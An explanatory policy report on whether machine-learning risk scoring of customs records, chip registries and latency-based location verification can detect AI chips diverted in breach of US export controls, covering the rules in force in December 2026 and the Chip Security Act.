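# Can machine learning risk targeting reliably police AI hardware supply chains?

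## How shipments are scored for risk, and why AI governance needs to know where chips go

Customs agencies cannot open every container, so they use software to give each shipment a risk score based on the records traders file about it, then inspect the shipments with the highest scores. This method, called risk targeting, is used to find drugs, weapons, undervalued goods and much else. A newer use would be to find diverted AI chips. AI chips are data-centre processors that companies use to train or run large AI models, and that they usually buy as part of a server. A chip is diverted when it goes to a user or country that the export rules forbid, often after a lawful first sale.

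In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs and enforces export controls, while US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) screens and inspects cargo at the border. Both have far too few staff to watch all the trade they oversee, so there is interest in machine learning, in which software learns from past cases what illicit shipments tend to look like. Whether this works matters beyond trade law, because several proposals for governing AI assume that governments can find out where large stocks of computing power are.

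### The route of one AI server

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips at issue and has them made in Taiwan. A server maker such as Super Micro Computer of California mounts the chips on boards, often eight to a machine, and sells the finished server to a distributor or directly to a data-centre operator. A freight forwarder, which arranges transport for others, books the cargo and prepares the papers. The server may then stop in a transit country such as Singapore on the way to the data centre. Sending goods through an intermediate country is called transshipment, and most of it is lawful.

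The central record is the customs declaration, in which a trader gives the parties, goods, value, weight, origin and destination of a shipment. It classifies the goods by HS code, a number from the international Harmonized System. For a server that a US plant assembles and a forwarder ships through a third country, the paper trail looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Who files | Record |
|---|---|---|
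| Chips travel from Taiwan to the US plant | Seller in Taiwan; US importer or its customs broker | Export declaration in Taiwan; import entry with CBP |
| Assembly and sale within the US | Nobody files with customs | Orders, invoices and serial numbers in company books |
| Licensing, where the rules require it | Exporter | Licence application to BIS |
| Server leaves the US | Exporter or its forwarder; carrier | Export declaration in the Automated Export System; cargo manifest |
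| Server enters the transit country | Local importer or broker | Import or transit declaration with local customs |
| Server leaves the transit country | The new exporter, or a forwarder | Export or transit declaration with local customs |
| Server reaches the data centre | Importer or broker at the last border | Import declaration; after that, only the owner's inventory |

Many different parties can be allowed to file the same document. CBP's new rule on electronic manifests for rail exports, as the accounting firm KPMG (2026) summarises it, lets the carrier, the exporter, the foreign buyer, a forwarder, a customs broker or anyone else with direct knowledge of the transaction file the data. US systems also hold no export declaration for a server built in Taiwan and sold to Malaysia, although US rules cover many such servers because of the technology in their chips.

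After delivery, the main official tool is the end-use check, a visit to confirm that the declared user has the goods and is using them as declared. BIS made about 1,000 of these checks in 2021, before the present controls on AI chips, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

One prosecution closely matches this route. Prosecutors accuse three men of conspiring to send US-assembled servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Two of them allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers from Super Micro, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Some of the equipment then allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes,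 according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). One defendant has pleaded guilty, one has pleaded not guilty and the third is at large. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. If the allegations are right, a real company placed the orders, and the equipment was diverted to China after the first sale.

### US export rules in December 2026

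Whether an exporter needs a licence generally depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The strictest rules for AI chips apply to China, Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo.

Some chips may go to China under licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau case by case. The ceiling is a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 21,000, a figure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles, together with a limit on memory bandwidth. The conditions are heavy:

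- The exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their own orders.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The recipient must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

Applications for stronger chips face a presumption of denial.

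Exporters need a licence to supply any company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed it in guidance of 31 May 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarises.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its newest change, an interim final rule, on public display on 16 November 2026. Such a rule takes effect without waiting for public comment, and the agency may amend it afterwards. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or reexport advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, which BIS says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers headquartered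 in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary may add countries after consulting other officials. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The five-country requirement changes what a declaration can reveal. In a Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes, shipments declared for Malaysia or Singapore appeared to be in order when they left, because neither destination then required a licence. Today the same shipments would need a licence or a qualifying American buyer, and a simple automatic check could catch a declaration that had neither. Machine learning adds little to that check, but it might help where the exporter misdescribes the goods or a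 front company poses as a subsidiary of an American firm.

The November rule also covers computing power that foreign customers rent over the internet. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. At the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip, that is about 570 chips. Commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, are exempt. The rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments,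 according to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced.

### How a shipment gets its score

Targeting starts with the declaration. Software compares its entries with rules, watch lists or past cases and computes a risk score. The agency sets a threshold, and officers look more closely at the shipments that score above it, inspect some or all of them, and record what they find. These recorded results are the labels that a machine-learning model later learns from.

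CBP uses the Automated Targeting System to score shipments for risk. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) describes it as a decision support tool that compares information on travellers, cargo and conveyances with law enforcement and intelligence data. The system also sorts the declarations that exporters file in the Automated Export System, compares them with rules and scores them, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Privacy Impact Assessment*.

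The best public account of how officers use risk scores comes from a related task, screening sea cargo arriving at US ports for security threats. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in *Supply Chain Security*. Each rule carried a weight, and CBP sorted the resulting scores into low, medium and high risk. Officers generally had to review the data on every medium-risk and high-risk shipment and hold the high-risk ones for examination. At all six ports the auditors visited, officers said they treated the score as a starting point and decided what to examine after further research, which included ordinary web searches.

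A set of weighted rules is easy to write down. Suppose an analyst gives 30 points to a shipment if the declared final recipient is a freight forwarder, 25 if the buyer is less than six months old, and 20 if the declared value is far too high for the HS code. The score is the sum

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where each r is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it does not, and each w is the weight the analyst chose. With a threshold of 50, a new buyer that names a forwarder as final recipient scores 55 and goes to an officer. Anyone can see why. The weights, however, are only as good as the analyst's judgement, and they stay as they are until somebody edits them.

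With a trained model, the analyst supplies past declarations and their labels, and an algorithm finds the weights. One of the simplest such models, logistic regression, estimates the probability that a shipment is illicit as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ)),

where the x's are features of the declaration and the algorithm picks b and the β's so that the probabilities fit the past labels as closely as possible. Models built from decision trees go further and pick up combinations that no analyst thought to write down, for instance a route that is suspicious only for one class of goods and only above a certain value. C.H. Robinson's *Customs Compliance in the Age of AI*, a logistics company's blog post for importers, has it that CBP's system now includes models trained on past seizures, audit results and trade data. That is a vendor's description, and it concerns imports.

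A trained model learns to identify illicit shipments only from labelled examples, and these labels are harder to obtain for AI chips than for ordinary contraband. An officer who finds cocaine in a crate can record the result on the spot, but a crate of AI servers may contain exactly what the declaration lists. The offence lies in where the crate goes next, so the label has to come from a later investigation or end-use check, if it comes at all.

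### Four measures of error

Suppose 1,000 shipments leave a port, 20 of them are illicit, and a scoring system flags 65 for inspection. These figures are invented.

| | Illicit | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all shipments that are illicit, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of illicit shipments that the system flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of lawful shipments that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged shipments that are illicit, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

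This system catches four in five illicit shipments (its recall), but only about one in four of the 65 shipments that officers open is illicit (its precision). That may still be a good result, because 65 shipments picked at random would contain one or two illicit ones on average. Overall accuracy, the share of all shipments that the system sorts correctly, is a poor guide, because this system scores 94.7% and one that never flagged anything would score 98%. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the four missed shipments, but officers would also have to inspect more lawful ones.

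An agency that inspects only the shipments it flags can fill in only the top row of the table. It can calculate its precision but not its recall or the base rate, because it can't tell the four missed shipments from the 931 lawful ones. To estimate recall and the base rate, it would also have to inspect some unflagged shipments at random. The performance measures that GAO found at CBP had this limitation. They were the percentages of high-risk shipments that did and did not contain a threat, which must add up to 100, so both express precision. CBP had also introduced a new set of weights in early 2011 without testing whether it worked better than the old one, and first measured its performance 18 months later. In 2015 the agency changed its procedures to require such comparisons and to set a performance target.

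### Why AI governance leans on the location of chips

A government that wants to limit or supervise the most powerful AI systems needs something it can observe, and chips are easier to observe than code or training data, which can be copied and sent across a border unseen. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, a few firms make and sell nearly all the advanced ones, and the largest AI projects need them in bulk. In 2023 CNAS said that a frontier general-purpose model required thousands or tens of thousands of chips, and proposed measures at the point of sale because so few companies dominate the market. A regulator that knew where chips were held in such quantities could check whether an export ban was holding, or whether the parties to an agreement on AI development had declared all their large data centres.

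In the same paper, CNAS said a primary enforcement problem was that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. It proposed a registry of exported chips, with inspections of a random sample. Other proposals rely on location verification, a feature that lets a chip provide evidence of roughly where it is. Risk scoring would mostly use records that already exist, so it would be cheaper to start, but it would depend on what traders write in those records.

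A chip's location does not show who is using it. A chip in its declared data centre in Malaysia may be working for a customer in Shanghai, which is why the November rule covers who uses the computing power as well as where the hardware goes. But regulators still need to track the chips, because they have little chance of checking the users if they do not know where the chips are.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

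Whether risk scoring is reliable depends on the job it is meant to do. The least demanding job is ranking cases for a limited number of inspectors. A score is reliable enough for this if it helps officers find more illicit shipments than their existing methods would with the same number of inspections. The hypothetical system above, with a precision of 25%, could pass this test even if it missed some illicit shipments.

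Deterrence requires more, because it depends on whether smugglers expect to profit. Someone who would earn $1 million from a consignment and lose $4 million if caught loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. Recall therefore matters more than precision. Enforcement after a flag matters too, since a smuggler loses nothing if the flag leads to no seizure or penalty. Smugglers also watch which shipments get through, so a system with a recall of 80% against last year's methods may do much worse once they change their papers and routes.

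The most demanding job is to prove to other parties, such as a legislature, an ally or a rival government, that no large diversion has happened, because the absence of discoveries then has to count as evidence. CNAS shows how random sampling can provide that evidence. If N chips out of a registered stock of S are missing, a chip drawn at random is in its place with probability 1 − N/S, and n such draws all find the chip in place with probability (1 − N/S)ⁿ. With a stock of 1 million chips and 10,000 missing, that probability falls to 10% at n = ln(0.1)/ln(0.99), or about 229 inspections. So 229 inspections that found every chip in place would give 90% confidence that fewer than 10,000 chips had been smuggled, and repeating them every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. The calculation assumes a complete registry, a random draw and inspectors who can't be fooled.

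Clean inspections of the highest-scoring shipments, however many there are, do not support conclusions about the uninspected ones, because those shipments are not a random sample. They would do so only if the agency knew its recall, the share of all illicit shipments that it flags, and it cannot learn that from the flagged shipments alone.

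## The case for machine learning in export enforcement

Supporters of machine learning in export enforcement argue mainly that it would help a small agency choose its cases better. In their view, BIS holds far more records than its staff can read, and smugglers leave patterns scattered across those records, such as new firms with large orders, shared addresses and odd routes. Software can find these patterns faster and more completely than a person with a search engine, they argue, and if it also ranks them well, the same staff will catch more smugglers. Supporters seldom claim that it could prove the absence of diversion.

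The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made this argument in December 2022. Its report, *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, draws on interviews with more than 50 officials, executives and technology experts. A Commerce Department official at the report's launch agreed that the department needed more advanced tools, according to Nextgov's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say* (2022).

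### More records than people to read them

In 2021 the United States recorded more than 32 million exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS had about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts to find the illegal ones, according to Axelrod (2024), its head of enforcement at the time, in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*. That is about 800,000 exports per analyst.

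CSIS found that these analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. The main government database of trade transactions held tens of billions of records, but parts of it crashed so often that running the same search twice in a row could return different results. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it.

Smugglers can hide the real buyer behind a shell company, which exists mainly on paper. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian and Chinese militaries could set one up in days, while US officials might need years to expose it. BIS can then add the company to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters may supply only under licence. But analysts need weeks or months to assemble the evidence for a listing, and the smuggler can register another company. One former official thought thousands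 of firms were missing from the list because BIS lacked the resources to analyse them.

### How a shared address can expose a shell company

A shell company's customs declaration can look ordinary because the suspicious facts are in other records, such as a company register or a customs filing from another country. A knowledge graph joins these records into a network. Each firm, director, address, phone number and shipment is a point, and each relation between two points, such as "director of" or "delivered to", is a link.

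Take an invented example. Palmgrove Data, a company in Kuala Lumpur, orders 40 AI servers. It is eight weeks old, it is on no list, and a search for its name finds only a tidy website. Three other records tell more:

- The company register gives Palmgrove's office as Unit 12-3 of an office block.
- An older entry puts Harbour Lane Trading, a firm that has since closed, at "12th floor, no. 3" in the same block.
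- A Malaysian customs record shows that Harbour Lane sent servers to a company in Shenzhen two years ago.

Software that recognises that the two addresses are the same can trace a path from Palmgrove through the office and Harbour Lane to Shenzhen. An officer can then check each link against the original record. CSIS counts being able to check the links as a main advantage of such systems, because agencies have to justify their actions in court.

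The hard part is to decide whether two records refer to the same firm or the same people, a task called entity resolution. A common method starts with the odds that the same people run two firms, before any details are compared, and multiplies them by a factor for each detail that matches:

new odds = starting odds × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

Here m is the probability of a match if the same people run both firms, and u is the probability of a match by coincidence. Suppose the starting odds that the same people run both firms are one to a million. A shared phone number with m = 0.8 and u = 0.00001 multiplies the odds by m/u, or 80,000, which raises them to 0.08, a probability of about 7%. If the directors also share a surname, with m = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the odds are multiplied by another 50 and rise to 4, a probability of 80%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the coincidences are independent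 of each other.

Machine learning can estimate the m's and u's from past cases. It can also help with the ranking, since a risk-scoring model can use the number of links between a buyer and a known smuggler as one feature.

CSIS gives the example of a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe that has the same phone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military. Real smugglers have left similar traces. BIS put 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey on the Entity List because, Axelrod said, hundreds of shell companies at those addresses had diverted more than $130 million of high-priority goods to Russia. But a shared address is only a lead, because company formation agents may lawfully register hundreds of companies at one office.

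### What the five- to tenfold estimate rests on

CSIS estimated that "relatively modest investments" could make BIS analysts 5 to 10 times as productive, but published no calculation behind the figure. The interviews support the claim that the old tools wasted much time, but they do not measure how much new ones would save. CSIS also looked at similar projects in other agencies, mainly to estimate the cost, which it put at $25 million a year for five years. One of the report's two funders was the company Accrete AI, which is another reason to treat the productivity estimate with caution.

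As a rough estimate, reversing the 80/20 split between searching and analysis, as CSIS intended, would give officers four times as much time for analysis. If software did all the searching, they would have five times as much, so saved search time alone could only just reach the bottom of CSIS's range. To become ten times as productive, they would also have to do each analysis in half the time.

BIS has since reported a much larger gain on a simpler task. With the National Security Agency, it built the Commerce Screening System, which went live in October 2024 and compares the foreign parties on licence applications with intelligence records. Axelrod said staff had previously checked about 800 applications a year by hand, while the new system could check all of the roughly 40,000 received. In two months it screened more than 7,300 applications and flagged over 420, or about 6%, for further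 examination by a licensing officer. The figures don't show how many of these involved violations, and Axelrod described the system as automated screening rather than machine learning.

The system also covers only exports with a licence application. The remote-access rule of November 2026 should widen its coverage, because many buyers of advanced chips in Malaysia, Singapore and the three other named countries will now appear on licence applications.

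### What BIS has and what Congress has paid for

Matt Borman, who left BIS in 2025 after more than two decades, said the agency's use of advanced data analysis had taken a "significant step up" under the Biden administration, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. He thought the agency still needed to do much more. Exporters use only about half the licences BIS approves, and the agency long had little idea which licensed goods left the country. Borman thought the next advance would be to learn what leaves third countries and where it goes. In the Palmgrove example, the Malaysian customs record provides this information, and without it the path stops at Harbour Lane.

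Even the government's own data are hard to combine. In June 2025 GAO found licence information spread across several classified and unclassified systems (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says*, 2025). In a May 2026 letter, Republican Senator Jim Banks complained of BIS's "antiquated core technologies, software, and databases" and asked which commercial tools it used and planned to buy (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026).

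BIS has asked for much more money since CSIS made its case, but mainly to hire people. For fiscal year 2026 it sought to raise its budget from $191 million to $303 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) allots $106 million of the increase to 226 enforcement posts and $6 million to 19 posts for engineers and other technical staff. Congress granted an extra $44 million, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026).

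The agency requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, including money for 290 more agents and 57 posts to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The House spending bill would provide the full amount, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

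A separate bill in the U.S. Congress, the BIS IT Modernization Act, is aimed at the software. It would authorise $25 million a year for fiscal years 2026 to 2029, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, the same yearly sum that CSIS proposed. The bill calls for tools to combine data and identify "evasive trade patterns and shell companies". A House committee approved it by 39 votes to 5 in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *BIS IT Modernization Act*. If it became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

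New tools also need experienced people to run them, and BIS has been losing staff. Turnover reached nearly 20%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

### Why AI chips look like a good target

CSIS observed that governments can more easily track products from concentrated industries, and products that are large, expensive and durable and need servicing after the sale. AI servers fit this description well. Because few companies make advanced chips, investigators could compare customs declarations with a handful of sales ledgers. A single server can cost several hundred thousand dollars, so even a small shipment is worth an officer's time.

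AI hardware also has few plausible buyers. An eight-chip server can draw around 10 kilowatts, so a company that orders 100 of them needs about a megawatt of electricity, plus cooling and a building. Software could compare each order with the buyer's age, finances and known data centres, and a two-month-old firm with a rented office would stand out. The same check would achieve little for cheap microchips, because almost any electronics firm might want them.

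But a concentrated industry does not guarantee that anyone will notice a diversion. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, obtained millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another firm, Sophgo. TSMC had made all the dies and knew who had ordered them. Yet BIS learned of the diversion only after a company that takes products apart to identify their components had alerted TSMC, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The senator concluded that BIS should buy this kind of commercial intelligence, which would also give its software better data.

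### Screening by chip and server makers

Sellers can look for diversion earlier than customs can. They see an order before the goods ship, negotiate with the buyer, record serial numbers and may later service the machines. In 2025 CNAS recommended that chip companies use software to scan for signs of smuggling, verify customers' addresses, ban resale in their contracts and regularly audit their distributors' sales data, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. The researchers acknowledged that these voluntary measures would work only with the industry's support.

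That support is uncertain, because a seller that rejects an order loses revenue. Companies also rely heavily on official lists, and CSIS argued that even a large compliance department will sometimes achieve little if the Entity List is years behind the shell companies. Employees who know how a company screens orders are also well placed to help a buyer pass, and the men charged over the Super Micro servers include people who worked for the company.

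Nvidia reorganised its compliance work in late 2026. In October, US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in its checks on smuggling (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). On 17 November, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, which will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. On 30 November, it created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to both the chief executive and the board. Nvidia had originally intended the officer to report to a board committee, according to *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* (Bonifacic, 2026). The change could matter when a suspicious order is large, because the chief executive is also responsible for sales.

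Nvidia will also require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and the company says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. These measures mostly concern chips that Nvidia has already sold, but they could also improve the screening of new orders. Each check records whether a past buyer still had the goods, which is the kind of label a model needs to score orders.

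### More leads do not mean better leads

CSIS measured the potential benefit of new software by analysts' productivity, but an analyst who produces ten times as many leads does not necessarily produce better ones. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Congress in July 2026 that its enforcement officials already had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). BIS says its agents handle an average of 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. CSIS foresaw the problem and asked for 48 more enforcement posts alongside the software.

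If agents can investigate K leads a month and a share p of those leads are sound, they will find at most K × p diversions, however many leads are waiting. With 20 investigations and 25% sound leads, the limit is five a month. Software that raises the number of leads from 100 to 1,000 does not change this limit by itself. The limit rises to ten if half of the 20 leads at the top of the list are sound, and falls to two if careless matching lowers the share to 10%.

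Supporters can reply that a larger pool gives the agency better leads to choose from, so the best 20 of 1,000 should beat the best 20 of 100. This is true if the risk scores put the good leads near the top. BIS's work with banks gives some idea of how many leads prove useful. Its analysts reviewed more than 1,400 reports that banks and other financial institutions had marked as possible export evasion, and acted on more than 160, or about one in nine, Axelrod said. Acting on a report could mean only passing a new lead to an agent, and people, not a model, had picked out the transactions. Whether trained models can rank cases better depends on their accuracy, and customs agencies have published far more evidence on that than BIS has.

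## The case for tracking the chips themselves

A risk score infers where a chip is from traders' declarations, which smugglers can falsify, so supporters of tracking want governments to check on the chip itself. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys. A model that scores only shipments declared as computer hardware would miss these. Even an honest declaration covers only one journey, and the owner can resell the server months after it clears customs.

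Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers take to China. CNAS used a simulation that extrapolates from known cases to estimate that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. With a range this wide, officials will struggle to judge whether any enforcement method, including risk scoring, is working.

### A registry, inspections and notices of resale

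The registry that CNAS proposed in 2023 would list each exported AI chip and its owner. Owners would have to report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost. BIS could collect the data by making reporting a condition of a licence that it would normally grant. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips from the registry at random and order their owners to present them at short notice.

An inspector could visit the site, but the cheapest option is for the owner to mail the chip to the nearest US commercial office. Staff there would check its identity, look for signs of tampering and use the package receipts to confirm where it came from. The deadline would be short, so that an owner who had sold the chip to China could not easily get it back in time. If the chip did not arrive, BIS could investigate the owner, visit its premises or temporarily bar the owner from buying more chips.

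Sampling that CNAS designed to detect losses of about 10,000 chips would probably miss a few stolen crates, but some capable systems need far fewer chips. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) noted that leading models for narrower tasks, such as writing code or predicting protein sequences, took only tens to hundreds of controlled chips to train. CNAS called keeping such small numbers out of China a "highly difficult problem for enforcement". It also urged BIS to group countries by the risk of chip diversion, which the November 2026 rule now does for five countries.

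In 2025 CNAS also proposed a notification rule, which would require companies to tell BIS about every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. CNAS thought BIS could impose this under its existing powers. Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells 40 servers to a firm in Kuala Lumpur, which sells them to a third company. At present, BIS may not learn of either sale. Under the rule, it would have a chain of owners to question if the servers later turned up in Shenzhen. A smuggler could still lie or file nothing, but would then also have broken the reporting rule, and that may be easier to prove than the smuggling.

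Registries and notices are still paperwork, so checking whether they are accurate requires inspecting the chip or querying it.

### Timing a reply from the chip

Location verification gets that answer over a network. In the version that lawmakers and researchers discuss most, it works like this:

1. A server at a known place, the landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back.
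3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number is new, nobody can have recorded the right reply in advance.
4. Software converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal has had at most half that time to travel each way, so the distance d in kilometres satisfies

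d ≤ 300 × t / 2.

A landmark in Singapore can check a chip that its owner has declared to be in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. If the chip's reply arrives 6 milliseconds after the landmark sends its message, the chip is at most 900 km away. It can't be in China, because Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and the Chinese mainland is further still. The chip is probably much closer than 900 km, because light in optical fibre travels at only about two-thirds of its full speed, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. Such delays can only make the chip look further away than it is, so a smuggler in Shenzhen gains nothing by forwarding the landmark's messages through a computer in Johor.

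A slow reply is much less informative. One that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km of the landmark, a circle that includes nearly all of China. The chip might be in Shenzhen, or in Johor behind a congested network. The check can therefore clear a chip but cannot show that it was diverted. It also works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule China out.

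For export controls, it is often enough to know which country a chip is in. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses similar tracking to guard its own AI chips against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Like any location record, the timing does not show who is using the chip. The check actually locates the secret key, so it fails if someone copies the key out of the chip. A chip that its owner keeps offline cannot respond to the check. One interviewee told Reuters that officials could at least separate the chips that had very likely not been smuggled from those that deserved a closer look.

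### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The main attempt to write such checks into US law is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers from both parties introduced in May 2025. The original Senate bill would have required location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The newest public text is slower and looser. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered it in June as an addition to the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be any of these:

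- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that a company can account for all its chips, from a US-headquartered firm, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- another method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

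The timetable runs from the day the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes a draft rule |
| 1 year | Commerce issues the final rule and the requirement begins |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more years | Commerce assesses whether to strengthen the mechanisms |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms |

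Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It might accept attestations from a large American cloud company, for example, and demand timed replies from a new firm in Malaysia. But an attestation is a company's own statement, and supporters of tracking want to stop relying on such statements. To limit the risk of relying on them, American firms that provide attestations would have to keep continuous control of the chips under the text, including during repair and disposal.

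*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, points out two other weaknesses in the version that a House committee approved in March. The "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, and Commerce may record each chip's location and user but does not have to. Both weaknesses remain in the June text, which is also weaker on reporting. The March version required Commerce to make companies tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, but under the June text the rule only "may include" such a duty.

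The Act now has a good chance of passing. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, and that three conservative groups urged House leaders in August to keep them. In November, Tiahrt (2026) argued against including them in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, warning of harm to the AI chip industry. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills. The final text was not yet out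 on 4 December, and its wording may differ from Huizenga's. If the June timetable survives and the bill becomes law this month, Commerce's report will be due in about July 2027 and the requirement in December 2027.

### Can chipmakers do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, co-sponsors the Act. He said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the measures in private technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for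 comment.

This is one side's account of a private conversation, but other evidence supports it. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Nvidia also announced its Fleet Intelligence tool in December 2025. So the basic check looks feasible. The association's "untested" objection is harder to dismiss, because a tool that works for cooperative customers may fail when the chip's owner wants to defeat it. Senator Tom Cotton, who sponsors the Senate bill, concedes in a letter that "no tool is foolproof".

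### Cost, security and the chips already abroad

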